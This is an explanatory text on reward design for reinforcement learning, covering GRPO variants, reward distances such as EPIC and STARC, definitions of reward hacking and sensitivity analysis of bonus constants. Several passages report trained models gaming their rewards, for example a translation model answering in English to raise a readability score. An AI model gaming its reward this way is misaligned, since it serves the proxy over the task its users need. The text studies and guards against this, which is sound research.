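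Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, trains a search agent with a five-term reward. The main term measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. The agent also gains points for answers that its sources support, and loses points for extra searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum answer length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

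Verma argues that different weights would only have moved the problem, because the agent could still earn the behavioural points without being right. There is good reason to believe this under GRPO, since shrinking all the behavioural weights by the same factor changes nothing in a group of equally wrong answers. Removing the extra terms did not solve the problem either. Verma reports that a run with only the overlap reward also collapsed, and that agents without behavioural rewards made far too many tool calls.

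### Three repairs on the same two groups

Researchers have proposed three fixes: removing the division by the standard deviation, normalising each reward separately, and giving the bonus only for correct answers. The table shows each fix applied to the two groups of eight.

| Method | Advantage of a formatted answer, all-wrong group, b = 0.1 | Same, b = 1 | Bonus above which the mixed group encourages wrong, formatted answers |
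|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1/3 |
| No division | 0.075 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.17 | 1.73 | 1/3 |
| Bonus only if correct | 0 | 0 | None |

(For separate normalisation, b is the weight on the format reward, and the figures leave out a final rescaling of the whole batch.)

### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the division by both the standard deviation and answer length. They object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped growing longer during training, and a 7B model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024.

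The bonus constant now has its full effect. In the earlier example of 100 hard questions, a bonus of 0.1 gives the format about twice as much total encouragement as correctness, and a bonus of 0.01 gives it about a fifth as much. But the designer still has to choose every constant. The threshold of 1/3 is also unchanged, because dividing an advantage by a positive number never changes its sign. The overall scale of the rewards now affects the size of each update again.

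Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the effect on format when they trained a 1.5B model to call tools. They used the reward scheme from *ToolRL* (2025), which gives between −3 and 3 points for correctness and 1 point for the right format. They averaged their results over five runs.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
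| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the model learned to call tools but not to follow the format, probably because the format bonus was too small and the division had been compensating for it. When all four answers in a group are equally correct and two have the right format, their advantages are ±0.5 without the division. When two answers score 3 for correctness and two score −3, the advantages are ±3. The division turns both into ±1. Repeating the experiment with a larger format bonus would test this explanation, because it would restore some of the lost format signal without restoring the division.

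The evidence from single-reward training is also mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally hurt final performance on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division helps by adapting the size of each update to the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dropping the division gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be valuable to learn from.

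*TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch of questions. A small bonus then stays small in a group where every answer is wrong, as long as the model solves some of the other questions in the batch.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds up the rewards before it normalises them, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If a designer gives two rewards the same weight but their standard deviations are 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

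In one experiment, a Llama model translated English into Japanese and received one score for accuracy and another for readability, which penalised difficult Japanese words. With GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English and scored 0.99 for readability.

MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds the results. Multiplying one reward by 10 has no effect under this method, but giving every reward equal influence is still a choice of weights. A language model acting as judge preferred translations from a model trained with MO-GRPO to the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons, against 42.6% for Dr. GRPO and 35.6% for GRPO.

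GDPO normalises in the same way but lets the designer multiply each reward's advantage by a weight before adding the advantages together. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch. In an all-wrong group, the correctness advantage is zero and the format advantage is 1.73 times the format weight, so the weight no longer cancels within the group. It still cancels in the final rescaling if no group in the batch has a mix of right and wrong answers, which can happen when the training set is very hard.

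On the mathematics tasks, with both weights at 1, all three models scored 2.3 to 6.3 points higher on AIME with GDPO than with GRPO, but still lower than before training. Normalising the rewards separately made better use of the length reward, but a short, wrong answer still received as much reward as a long, correct one.

In a coding experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues added 1 point to the reward for any program that ran without an error, even if its output was wrong. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell on all four test sets, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one of them. The share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

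Verma, however, reports four failed runs with GDPO. Under GDPO, if seven of eight answers have the right format, the eighth has a format advantage of −2.65 times the weight, so a reward that the model already earns nearly every time can still account for much of the training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives less weight to such rewards. It keeps the designer's weights but multiplies each by a factor for that reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets GDPO's weights by hand, using 1.0 for correctness and 0.5 for format in an example for a popular training library.

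### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Liu, Dong and colleagues also changed the length reward so that only correct answers within the limit earn it. The results for the 7B model, with both weights at 1, were:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length bonus | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length bonus | 53.1% | 0.2% |
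| GRPO, bonus only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, bonus only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditional bonus beat the untrained model's accuracy, but its 2.3-point lead is equivalent to less than one of the 30 problems. The fall in overlong answers from 85.6% to 12.3% is much more convincing.

The share of overlong answers also rose more steadily as Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25. The switching values again suggest why. The average reward is now p(1 + w) for a short answer and still q for a long one, so the short answer is better when w is above (q − p)/p. For the problem with chances of 30% and 60%, the switching value rises from 0.3 to 1. It is only 0.2 for chances of 50% and 60%, and 7 for 5% and 40%. These values are more widely spread than before, so each reduction in the weight is likely to change the best length for some problems.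 If the model can never solve a problem within the limit, no bonus makes a short answer better.

*OpenReward* (2025) found something similar when training a model to use tools to judge long answers. When the model earned a tool reward only for correct judgments, changing the reward's weight had little effect on performance. When it earned the reward even for incorrect judgments, it learned to collect the reward without judging correctly. Without any tool reward, it stopped using tools and guessed.

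Verma uses a gradual version for the search agent, multiplying the behavioural terms by F/(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the overlap score, from 0 to 1. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. The weights inside the behavioural terms remain, however, and can still cause problems. If the penalties for searching add up to more than 1.37 points, a perfect answer earns less than the zero earned by a completely wrong one. Because completely wrong answers incur no search penalties, the reward also does nothing to limit searching on questions that the agent can't answer.

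A conditional bonus can also reward unnecessary behaviour on easy questions. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added 0.1 points for correct answers that used an image-cropping tool, and both the benefit and the harm from tool calls increased. If a model is right 90% of the time without the tool, calling it increases the expected reward even if accuracy falls, as long as it stays above 0.9/1.1, or about 82%.

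The last row of the repairs table points to another drawback. In both groups of eight, no answer is both correct and formatted, so the model learns nothing about the format from the conditional bonus. This matters most for base models that can't yet use the markers, which gained the most from Jin and colleagues' unconditional bonus. A designer could give the format bonus regardless of correctness until most answers have the right format, and then give it only to correct answers.

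## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A designer who adds a bonus has two reward functions, the intended one and the shaped one. Loop tests and switching values check the bonus only against policies the designer has thought of. Researchers have therefore looked for a reward distance, a single number that measures how far apart two reward functions are and that a program can calculate without training a policy.

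Comparing the rewards number by number doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies, and adding a potential-based term can do the same. Two reward functions can also have almost equal values but rank every pair of policies in opposite orders, as when one is a reward function multiplied by 0.001 and the other is the same function multiplied by −0.001.

### EPIC, step by step

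In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that ignores both rescaling and potential-based shaping.

The first step is to collect a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The sample might come from an agent that acts at random.

The second step replaces each reward with a canonical form, which is the same for all versions of a reward function that differ only by potential-based shaping:

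C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

Here M(s) is the average reward for leaving s with a random action and landing in a random state, and M̄ is the average of M over all states. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, M(s) and the reward for leaving s both fall by 1. The formula subtracts M(s), so the change cancels.

In an example with three squares, the potentials are −2, −1 and 0, there is no task reward, and γ = 0.9. A move from the middle square to the last earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1. The average potential is −1, so M is −0.9 for the last square and 0.1 for the middle one, and M̄ is 0.1. The canonical form is 1 + 0.9 × (−0.9) − 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, as it should be for a reward function that consists only of shaping.

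The third step calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over the sampled transitions and turns it into a Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Tripling every reward in the coin game leaves the distance at 0, but tripling only the coin bonus raises it.

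Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a point that moves along a line towards the origin. One reward function rewarded only being near the origin, and a second added potential-based shaping. The EPIC distance between them was less than 0.001. Correlating the returns of whole episodes gave a distance of 0.56, because the total shaping reward depends on the starting state, which was random. A rough EPIC calculation for this task took 17 seconds.

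Two reward functions can be a positive distance apart and still have the same best policy. In a small gridworld, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions that have the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, but different best policies if it sometimes slips. The EPIC distance is 0.27 in both cases, because the calculation doesn't use the environment's actual transition probabilities.

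EPIC can't locate a switching value either. As a designer raises a bonus constant, the canonical form changes in proportion, so the distance changes smoothly. In the coin game, the best route changes at w = 1.75, but the distance has no jump or kink there.

### What a small distance guarantees

The distance is useful if it limits the regret, which is the return lost under the intended reward by optimising a different one. Gleave and colleagues prove that, for finitely many states and actions,

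regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the intended rewards. K accounts for the difference between the sample and the behaviour of the two optimal policies. If either policy makes some transition 50 times as often as it occurs in the sample, at any point in time, K must be at least 50. If it makes a transition that the sample lacks entirely, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

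The bound therefore requires some knowledge of the optimal policies, which a designer lacks before training. Gleave and colleagues recommend a sample that covers all plausible transitions.

### How a crash penalty disappears

In a one-state task, a driver faces the same choice at every step. Each step brings some progress, which has a variance of 1, and occasionally a crash, which is independent of the progress. The intended reward is the progress made, minus 10 if the driver crashes. A designer considers lowering the penalty to 1.

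With one state, the canonical form only subtracts the average reward, so the EPIC distance depends directly on the correlation between the two rewards. Let q be the fraction of sampled steps with a crash, and v = q(1 − q) its variance. Then

ρ = (1 + 10v) / √((1 + 100v)(1 + v))

At one crash in 1,000 steps, ρ is 0.963 and the distance is 0.14. At one in 100,000, ρ is 0.9996 and the distance is 0.014. In the last column of the table, the penalty is replaced with a bonus of 10 for crashing.

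| Crashes in the sample | Penalty cut from 10 to 1 | Penalty of 10 turned into a bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

When crashes are rare, the distance is proportional to the square root of their frequency, so a sample with a hundredth as many crashes gives about a tenth of the distance. In a sample from a very careful driver, a reward function that gives a bonus for crashes looks almost identical to one that punishes them.

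The best policy can still change. Suppose the sample comes from a cautious driving style, and a faster style would gain an extra 0.5 points of progress per step but crash on one step in ten. The two styles score equally when the crash penalty is about 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the cautious style is better with a penalty of 10 and the fast style is better with a penalty of 1. Under the intended penalty of 10, switching to the fast style loses about half a point per step.

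The regret bound still holds, but it becomes useless. The fast style crashes 100 times as often as a sample with one crash in 1,000, and 10,000 times as often as a sample with one crash in 100,000. From the first sample to the second, K rises at least a hundredfold while the distance falls only tenfold. The guarantee therefore gets weaker, but a designer who looked only at the distance would see an improvement.

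Gleave and colleagues deliberately built a similar trap. In a maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal, their "Mirage" reward is correct everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares it with a reward function learned from labelled examples ("Regression"). The first three columns give the EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on samples from different policies. The last column gives the true return of agents trained on each reward.

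| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

With the expert's sample, the measured distance between Mirage and the true reward is zero, apart from sampling error, because the expert goes straight to the goal and almost never comes near the remote spot. The mixture exposes the problem because the expert's moves take the point around the wall and the random moves then make it stray. A designer testing a bonus can likewise make sure the sample includes many examples of the rewarded or penalised event, even if someone has to stage them.

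### Leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form averages rewards over randomly paired states, so it includes transitions that can't happen, such as a robot crossing a room in a single step. This makes the result independent of the environment's dynamics, but less reliable when the reward function is a neural network trained only on real transitions, because the network's outputs for impossible transitions are arbitrary.

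Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, changed which transitions enter the averages. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to predict where each action would lead from s and from s′, and averages the rewards over those predicted moves. The last average in the formula still includes some pairs of states that don't form real transitions, but they are much closer to real ones than EPIC's. The final step is again the Pearson distance.

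They tested both distances on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to bring its tip to a target. They trained one reward model on labelled rewards and another on preferences between trajectories, and then trained agents on each. With samples from a random policy, the results were:

| Reward model | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
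| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC places the worse model closer to the true reward, while DARD ranks the two models correctly. But the two DARD distances differ by only 0.014, even though one model's agents earned well over twice as much as the other's, so the size of the distance is a poor predictor of how well an agent will do.

A hand-written bonus can cause the same problem. If a car earns points for each metre of progress, an imaginary jump across the map earns thousands, and such jumps can dominate EPIC's averages. DARD avoids most of them, as long as the environment behaves like its transition model. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because small errors in the reward model then outweigh the real differences. This happens with a smooth distance penalty and short time steps.

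DARD doesn't solve the problem of rare crashes, because it still calculates the correlation over a sample. Wulfe and colleagues don't provide a regret bound either.

### STARC and the order of all policies

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) looked for distances that bound regret from above and below. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances computed by putting both reward functions in a canonical form, dividing each by its size, and measuring how far apart the results are.

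The canonical form removes potential-based shaping and one further difference that can't affect the ranking of policies. Suppose an action leads to a crash 10% of the time. A penalty of 10 for the crash and a penalty of 1 for every use of the action have the same expected value, so all policies have the same expected return under both. EPIC treats these as different reward functions, and STARC treats them as the same. (They aren't the same for a learner, which has to wait for a crash to discover the first penalty but meets the second one immediately.)

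One way to calculate the canonical form is to pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and work out each action's advantage over that policy's average behaviour. A program can estimate these advantages in any environment where it can train an agent.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove the following for a given environment with finitely many states and actions. Let J₁ be the expected return under the intended reward, J₂ the expected return under the other reward, and d the STARC distance between the two reward functions.

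- If J₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) is at most U · d · (max J₁ − min J₁), where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards.
- There is always some pair of policies for which J₂ ranks π₂ at least as high but the loss is at least L · d · (max J₁ − min J₁), for another positive constant L.
- The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

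The first result covers any change of policy that looks like an improvement under J₂, even if training never reaches the optimum. It also measures the loss relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies. EPIC has no such guarantee. Its bound uses the size of the rewards, which can be very large even if the choice of policy makes little difference. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also show that EPIC and DARD can both give a positive distance between reward functions that rank all policies identically. Their example for DARD is a cycle of three states in which every action leads to the next state. The two rewards differ only on transitions that never happen, but DARD's averages include some of these.

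In the driving task, the two penalties rank the cautious and fast styles in opposite orders, so an exact STARC calculation gives the largest possible distance, whereas EPIC gives 0.14 or 0.014. STARC compares the expected reward of each action, so its result depends on how often each style crashes, not on how often crashes occur in the sample. Estimating those crash rates still takes a great many trials when crashes are rare.

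Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions and compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measures size the same way. Other choices for the second and third steps raised the STARC figure to 0.873, while one combination lowered EPIC's to 0.052. STARC is a real improvement, but even its best correlation leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. Random rewards are also very different from a task reward plus one large constant for a rare event, so these figures may not apply to hand-written bonuses.

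In large environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples and is much less precise. In Reacher, the researchers compared the true reward with four others, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a smaller reward for a second target | 1.26 |
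| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distance between the task reward and a potential-shaped copy of it should be 0. The researchers think errors accumulate instead of cancelling because the calculation adds up absolute differences. The estimates still put candidate rewards in the right order, which is enough for choosing between them, but a single estimate of 0.9 is hard to interpret on its own. A designer can get a baseline by measuring the distance to the potential-shaped copy first.

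### When a bonus can be exploited

A related question is whether improving a policy under the shaped reward could ever make it worse at the task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward used in training a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that each reward function strictly prefers a different one. If there is no such pair, the two are unhackable. Unhackable rewards may still differ over ties, with one treating two policies as equal and the other preferring one of them.

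"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two reward functions are unhackable over all stationary policies, including those that choose actions at random, then either both rank all policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return. (The abstract mentions only the second possibility, but potential-based shaping is an example of the first.) Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the optimum.

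Skalse, Howe and colleagues use a cleaning robot as an example. The owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 point each. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for the attic. If the robot must choose a fixed list of rooms to clean, it has eight options, and the bonus never reverses the owner's preference between any two of them. Cleaning only the attic earns 1.5 points, still less than the 2 points for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. The bonus would have to exceed 1 to reverse that preference.

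If the robot can also choose at random, the bonus is hackable. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 to the owner and earns a shaped reward of 1.5. Cleaning the bedroom every day and the kitchen one day in four is worth 1.25 and earns 1.25. The owner prefers the second policy, but the first earns more shaped reward. A smaller bonus produces the same conflict when the robot cleans the kitchen on a smaller share of days.

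The theorem implies that adding a bonus to the task reward preserves the ranking of all policies only if the bonus is the sum of a rescaling of the task reward, a potential-based term, and a term whose expected value is zero for every action. Any other bonus reverses the ranking of at least one pair of policies, however small its constant.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The bonus doesn't change the robot's best policy, which is still to clean all three rooms. Skalse, Howe and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. A bad pair of policies matters only if training is likely to move from the better one to the worse one, and the theorem doesn't cover how likely that is.

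### Comparing with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a less strict definition based on a reference policy, such as the way people drive now. A reward function counts as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy optimal for it earns less true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition.

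Under this definition, a designer can add a bonus that changes the best policy, as long as the result is no worse than the reference policy. Whether a bonus is hackable therefore depends on the reference chosen. In the coin game, a bonus of 2 per coin makes route C optimal, with a task return of 2. This bonus is hackable if the reference is the direct route, which has a task return of 10, but not if it is a 38-step route without coins, which has a task return of 1.

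In both cases the correlation between the shaped reward and the task reward is exactly 1, because neither reference policy ever picks up a coin. The correlation doesn't account for rewards on events that the reference policy never causes, just as EPIC doesn't account for rewards on transitions missing from its sample. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an advantage of their definition, because in realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is often badly wrong in states the reference policy rarely visits.

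Their main theorem limits the harm if the trained policy stays close to the reference:

gain in true return ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy return − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Each gain is relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state and action. It is calculated by dividing the new policy's frequency for each state and action by the reference's, averaging these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1. If the new policy goes somewhere the reference never does, the theorem doesn't apply, which rules out route C.

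This bound handles rare crashes better than the EPIC distance does in the example of the two driving styles. The cautious style is the reference, and a crash counts as its own state. If the cautious style crashes once in 1,000 steps, √(1 − r²) is 0.27 and √χ² is at least 3.1, so the subtracted term is at least 0.85. At one crash in 100,000 steps, √(1 − r²) falls to 0.028 but √χ² rises to at least 32, and the term is at least 0.90. Changing to the fast style gains only about 0.4 under the reduced penalty, so the theorem guarantees no improvement in either case. Rarer crashes raise the correlation, but they also raise χ² because the fast style becomes more unusual relative to the reference, and the two effects nearly cancel.

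Laidlaw and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method that maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. One of their five tests has an added bonus. A robot in a gridworld should water tomatoes, but it also earns a reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The median true returns over five runs were:

| Training | True return |
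|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.9 |
| Proxy with the bonus, no penalty | 2.4 |
| Penalty for choosing different actions (KL) | 6.3 |
| Penalty for visiting different states and actions (χ²) | 9.2 |
| True reward | 8.5 |

The KL penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions, as is common in training language models. It helped little here, probably because changing a few actions is enough to take the robot to the sprinkler and keep it there. Training with the χ² penalty did slightly better than training on the true reward, so the true-reward runs can't have reached the best policy.

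These figures use the best penalty strength in each case, chosen by true return. A designer with a goal metric can choose it that way too, but one without has to rely on the theorem's suggestion, which depends on r. The method also replaces one constant with another, the penalty strength, although Laidlaw and colleagues report good results over a wide range of values. A policy that must resemble the reference will miss any good strategy that is very different from it.

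### Comparing with human rankings

In principle, all these methods compare the shaped reward with an intended one. Muslimani and colleagues object that EPIC and DARD need a ground-truth reward, which designers often don't have. This requirement matters less when a designer adds a coin bonus to a known task reward than when they have to write a driving reward from scratch.

Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the measure from the Hungry Thirsty user study, needs only a person's rankings. It is Kendall's τ_b between those rankings and the ranking by return. With P agreements and Q disagreements, the full formula, including the correction for ties, is

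(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function and Y those that tie only in the person's ranking. The person doesn't have to compare every pair. Practitioners who had the coefficient also reported a lower mental workload, by a factor of 1.5.

The items in a ranking can be gambles as well as single trajectories, which makes the measure suitable for rare events. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. If the person would rather leave the car parked than take the gamble, the reward function orders five of the six pairs as the person does, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Lowering the crash return below −90 makes the gamble worth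 less than 0 and raises the coefficient to 1.

Without the gamble, the person would rank only the safe trip, the parked car and the crash, so the coefficient would be 1 for any negative crash return, even −1. To check the size of a crash penalty, a designer therefore has to ask about risks, as in the calculation of indifference points for driving.

The comparisons can include a crash that happens once in a million trips, so rare events still affect the coefficient. But every comparison counts equally. A reward function that ranks 147 pairs correctly and wrongly ranks a deadly risk as acceptable in the 148th has a coefficient of 0.99, so the list of disagreements is worth reading as well as the number. People may also find it hard to say whether they would accept a crash risk of one in 100,000 but not one in 10,000, and a ranking based on guesses can't determine how large the crash penalty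 should be.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if all trajectories share the same distribution of starting states. This condition avoids the problem that made the comparison of episode returns on the line misleading. The proof also assumes episodes that never end, so harmless shaping can change the coefficient if a person ranks short clips that stop at different points.

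Using the coefficient to write a reward function still takes work. In the Lunar Lander study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, participants who tuned a reward by hand went through about 40 versions. The paper therefore introduces Soft-TAC, a variant that a training program can use to learn the reward function from people's preferences between trajectories. It proves that the best reward function under Soft-TAC agrees with those preferences, and that noise in the preference data doesn't change which function is best. A designer who uses Soft-TAC no longer picks the constants by hand, but the learned reward still depends on which trajectories people compared.

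## A procedure for testing dependence on bonus values

A reward distance changes smoothly as a bonus grows, so it can't locate the value at which the best policy changes. A designer can calculate that value exactly for a small model, but for anything larger has to train agents at several bonus values and compare what they do. An invented office-cleaning robot can illustrate both methods.

### The goal and the constants

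The robot works in shifts of 120 steps. At each step it either sweeps or visits its dock, which cleans its filter. A sweep collects 12 grams of dust with a clean filter, 10 with a dusty one and 6 with a clogged one. Each sweep also makes the filter one stage dirtier, until it is clogged. The goal metric is the dust collected per shift, and the designer counts falls down the stairs separately.

Before changing anything, the designer writes down every number that training depends on:

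| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| Reward per gram of dust | 1 |
| Bonus for each visit to the dock, w | 6 |
| Penalty for each sweep, k | 1 |
| Penalty for each fall | 500 |
| Discount factor, γ | 0.9 |
| Time limit | 120 steps, which training does not treat as an ending |

The designer added w because early agents rarely visited the dock, and k to discourage pointless sweeping.

The time limit belongs on the list because it can change the result even when the reward stays the same. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to drive the underpowered car out of its valley, and cut episodes off after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. With the shorter limits, the average score looked better and varied less between runs, because an agent that got stuck had less time to lose points.

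### Reward ranging

Reward ranging finds how far a constant can move before the best policy changes. Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, do this with the Bellman equation, in four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current constants. The robot should sweep twice and visit the dock when its filter is clogged.
2. For each state and each alternative action, calculate the return the agent would lose by taking that action once and then going back to the best policy.
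3. Calculate how much that loss changes when the constant rises by 1. Each policy's return is a straight line in the constant, so the loss is too.
4. Find where each loss reaches zero. The nearest such values above and below the current constant are the ends of the range.

For the docking bonus, the calculation gives the following table. It leaves out falls, because nobody yet knows how often they happen.

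| Filter | Best action | Loss from the other action at w = 6 | Change in loss per extra point of w | Loss reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Sweep | 2.84 | −0.70 | w = 10.05 |
| Dusty | Sweep | 0.44 | −0.37 | w = 7.2 |
| Clogged | Dock | 3.56 | +0.37 | w = −3.64 |

The policy is therefore best for any w between −3.64 and 7.2. To find the next range, the designer sets w just above 7.2, solves the problem again, and repeats the steps.

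| Docking bonus w | Best policy | Dust per shift | Dock visits per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −3.64 | Never dock | 730 g | 0 |
| −3.64 to 7.2 | Dock when clogged | 880 g | 40 |
| 7.2 to 11 | Dock after every sweep | 720 g | 60 |
| Above 11 | Stay on the dock | 0 g | 120 |

The value of 10.05 in the first table is not a switching value, because another policy already has a higher return at that bonus. The discount factor γ matters little here. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the first positive switching value only from 7.2 to 7.02.

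Tan and Hartman's example is a shop that sells an item for $150 and whose customers want 0, 1 or 2 items per period. The manager estimates that placing an order costs $40 and that owing a customer an item costs $100. The best policy is to restock to three items whenever fewer than two remain. It stays best if the true ordering cost is between 46% below the estimate and 4% above it.

The upper margin is narrow, but just past the limit the old policy is still almost as good as the new one. When one item is left, skipping an order once loses the shop $0.85 out of an expected $858.50. When a designer has added a bonus, however, the margin measures only training reward, and policies with nearly equal training reward can perform differently on the actual task. At w = 7.2, the robot's two policies tie on discounted reward, but one collects 160 grams less dust per shift.

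### Several constants at once

Testing one constant at a time can miss a change that two of them cause together. The robot's designer can raise w by 20% before the best policy changes if k stays at 1, or raise k by 120% if w stays at 6. But raising either constant makes sweeping less attractive relative to docking, and the best policy changes when w + k reaches 8.2. Raising both by 18% increases the sum from 7 to 8.26 and changes the best policy, although each constant is still within the range found by varying it alone.

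Tan and Hartman calculate a joint tolerance, the largest percentage error that all the constants can have at once without changing the best policy. For each state and alternative action, they divide the loss by the sum of the absolute values of the constants' effects on it, then take the smallest result. For the robot this is 1.2/7, or 17%. For the shop it is 2%, falling to 1% if the costs can also change from one period to the next.

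All these calculations assume that the designer knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. If those probabilities are also uncertain, a policy's return is usually no longer a linear function of the unknowns. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) handles that case for a fixed policy. In an example with three states (healthy, sick and dead), it varies up to eight parameters together and finds the exact combinations of probabilities and rewards that keep the total reward above a threshold.

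### Policies that are best for some weight

A designer can also list every policy that some bonus would make best and then choose among them by the goal metric, rather than starting from a bonus. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, such a list is called a convex coverage set, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as a set of policies containing at least one best policy for every possible weighting of the objectives. For positive docking bonuses, the last three policies in the robot's table form such a set.

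The convex hull, the set of all policies that are best for some weighting, is usually infinite. For example, at w = 7.2 the robot could toss a coin whenever its filter is dusty, and every bias of the coin would give the same return. A coverage set leaves out these duplicates, and a finite one always exists if there are finitely many states and actions.

Docking when clogged collects the most dust, so the robot's designer can pick that policy from the list and choose a bonus well inside its range. If shaping is still necessary for learning, a potential-based term is safe to add. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it does not change the Pareto front, which is the set of policies that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another.

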